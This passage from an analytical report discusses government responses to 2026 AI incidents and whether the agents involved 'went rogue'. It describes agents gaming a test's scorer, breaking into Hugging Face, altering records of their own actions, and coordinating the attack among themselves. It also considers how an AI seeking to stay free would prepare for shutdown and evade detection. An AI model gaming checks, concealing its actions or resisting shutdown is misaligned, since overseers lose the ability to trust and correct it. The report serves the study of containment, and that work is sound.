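This was about the easiest coalition two rivals could form. Each company had already made its own version of the discovery, so neither gave the other an advantage by talking. Both answer to the same government, and neither had to stop training a model or believe the other's account of an attack. They also had time to agree on the wording of the statement, because a mathematical weakness stays the same until somebody exploits it, whereas an escaped AI might spread during the negotiations. Secrecy would also protect less against a rogue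 AI, because AI models found these weaknesses and another capable model might find them again.

The statement does show that the two companies can promptly issue a joint warning despite competing with each other. Cooperation would be harder in a rogue-AI crisis where the escaped model belonged to one of them, because the other could gain customers by staying out of it.

### What governments have done since

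RAND's players wanted a back channel to China. On 26 September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set one up for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Kelly and colleagues noted that US officials had announced plans for such a line before the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and China had now agreed to one. *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions the channel in one sentence and does not specify who would answer a call or what kind of incident would justify one.

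A channel also does not commit either side to slowing down. After meeting Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In Optimal China, the run in which China was the worried country, a confident American government saw no reason to accept a pause. Trump's remark is consistent with that run, though Washington was still willing to talk about incidents. For a leading country, sharing warnings is a much smaller concession than giving up its lead, so governments may agree to share warnings long before they consider giving up a lead.

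On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the British foreign intelligence service MI6, called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting with China. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) quotes her as saying that the two countries "need not agree on everything". Her appeal is notable because her service would normally be the one warning that a hotline might give secrets away. Metreweli also said that nobody can recall a model after its release, a problem the European officials could not solve when an open-weight competitor to FlowGPT appeared.

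Britain wants to extend such arrangements to more countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the prime minister's office proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. CIGI's proposed coalition might have to do without the United States and China. Both are in the G20, so they could join the compact, though its terms might have to be vague for both to sign.

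Britain has begun work on several things that players asked for. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued on 12 October, says the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute will work on how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warns that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments plan for. The government will consider how companies and operators of essential services should report serious incidents and near misses, and whether a new cybersecurity law should cover the loss of control of AI. Pilot projects using AI have found and helped to fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems, which begins the kind of assessment of exposed infrastructure that European players lacked.

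Australia has set up a taskforce and carried out a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Most of the announced measures are still commitments to develop plans. The announcement does not specify who could order a data centre to disconnect or how quickly. Robot Insurgency players doubted they had this power more than any other.

No government appears to have publicly announced a loss-of-control exercise since the incidents. The 2025 Canadian workshop remains the clearest public example of a government discussing the subject in advance. A ministry could easily rehearse the Medicare case by sending a realistic warning to its own public inbox at 2.42 am and timing how long the news takes to reach a minister.

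### Did the agents go rogue?

Deven Desai, who teaches business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks "rogue" is the wrong word. In Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), he argues that the agents pursued the goals people had given them, by any means that nobody had blocked. Computer scientists have known about this problem for decades. He thinks calling the agents rogue suggests that companies could have done little to prevent the attacks, when they had failed to specify limits.

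Much of the evidence fits. The Medicare agent had been told to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal after failing to get into another agency's data. OpenAI (2026) described the models in the Hugging Face attack as "hyperfocused" on solving a test. The company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, so people had unintentionally helped create the behaviour.

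Some of the agents' actions went beyond carelessness. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's request. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as earned. They altered records of their own actions, and one agent that had taken the lead often assigned this work to others. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported no attempt at concealment in its own four cases, but judged that its models had acted recklessly and discounted signs that the systems they were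 attacking were real.

Part of the disagreement is about what "rogue" implies. In the exercises, an AI can be rogue without malice. OpenAI's agents were rogue in that sense for several days in July, because the company did not want the attack and could not control it without knowing about it. Desai is right that this does not excuse the company. A developer that fails to contain its agents is responsible for what they do, even when they are out of its control.

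The agents' aims do matter for predicting what would happen next. An agent pursuing a test score has no reason to continue once the test ends. It does not need to survive a shutdown, so it has no reason to leave copies elsewhere or wait for a better moment. These agents also ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end the attack by stopping them. A capable AI that wanted to stay free would prepare for a shutdown before doing anything conspicuous. Containing the July agents therefore gives little evidence about whether anyone could contain such an AI.

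The known incidents may also underrepresent agents that hide their tracks, because those break-ins are harder to discover. Suppose careless agents carry out 100 break-ins and investigators discover 90, while agents that hide their tracks carry out ten and investigators discover one. Concealment would then appear in about 1% of known break-ins, when the true share was about 9%. AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents, but those investigations can correct the count only to the extent that the agents' records are intact.
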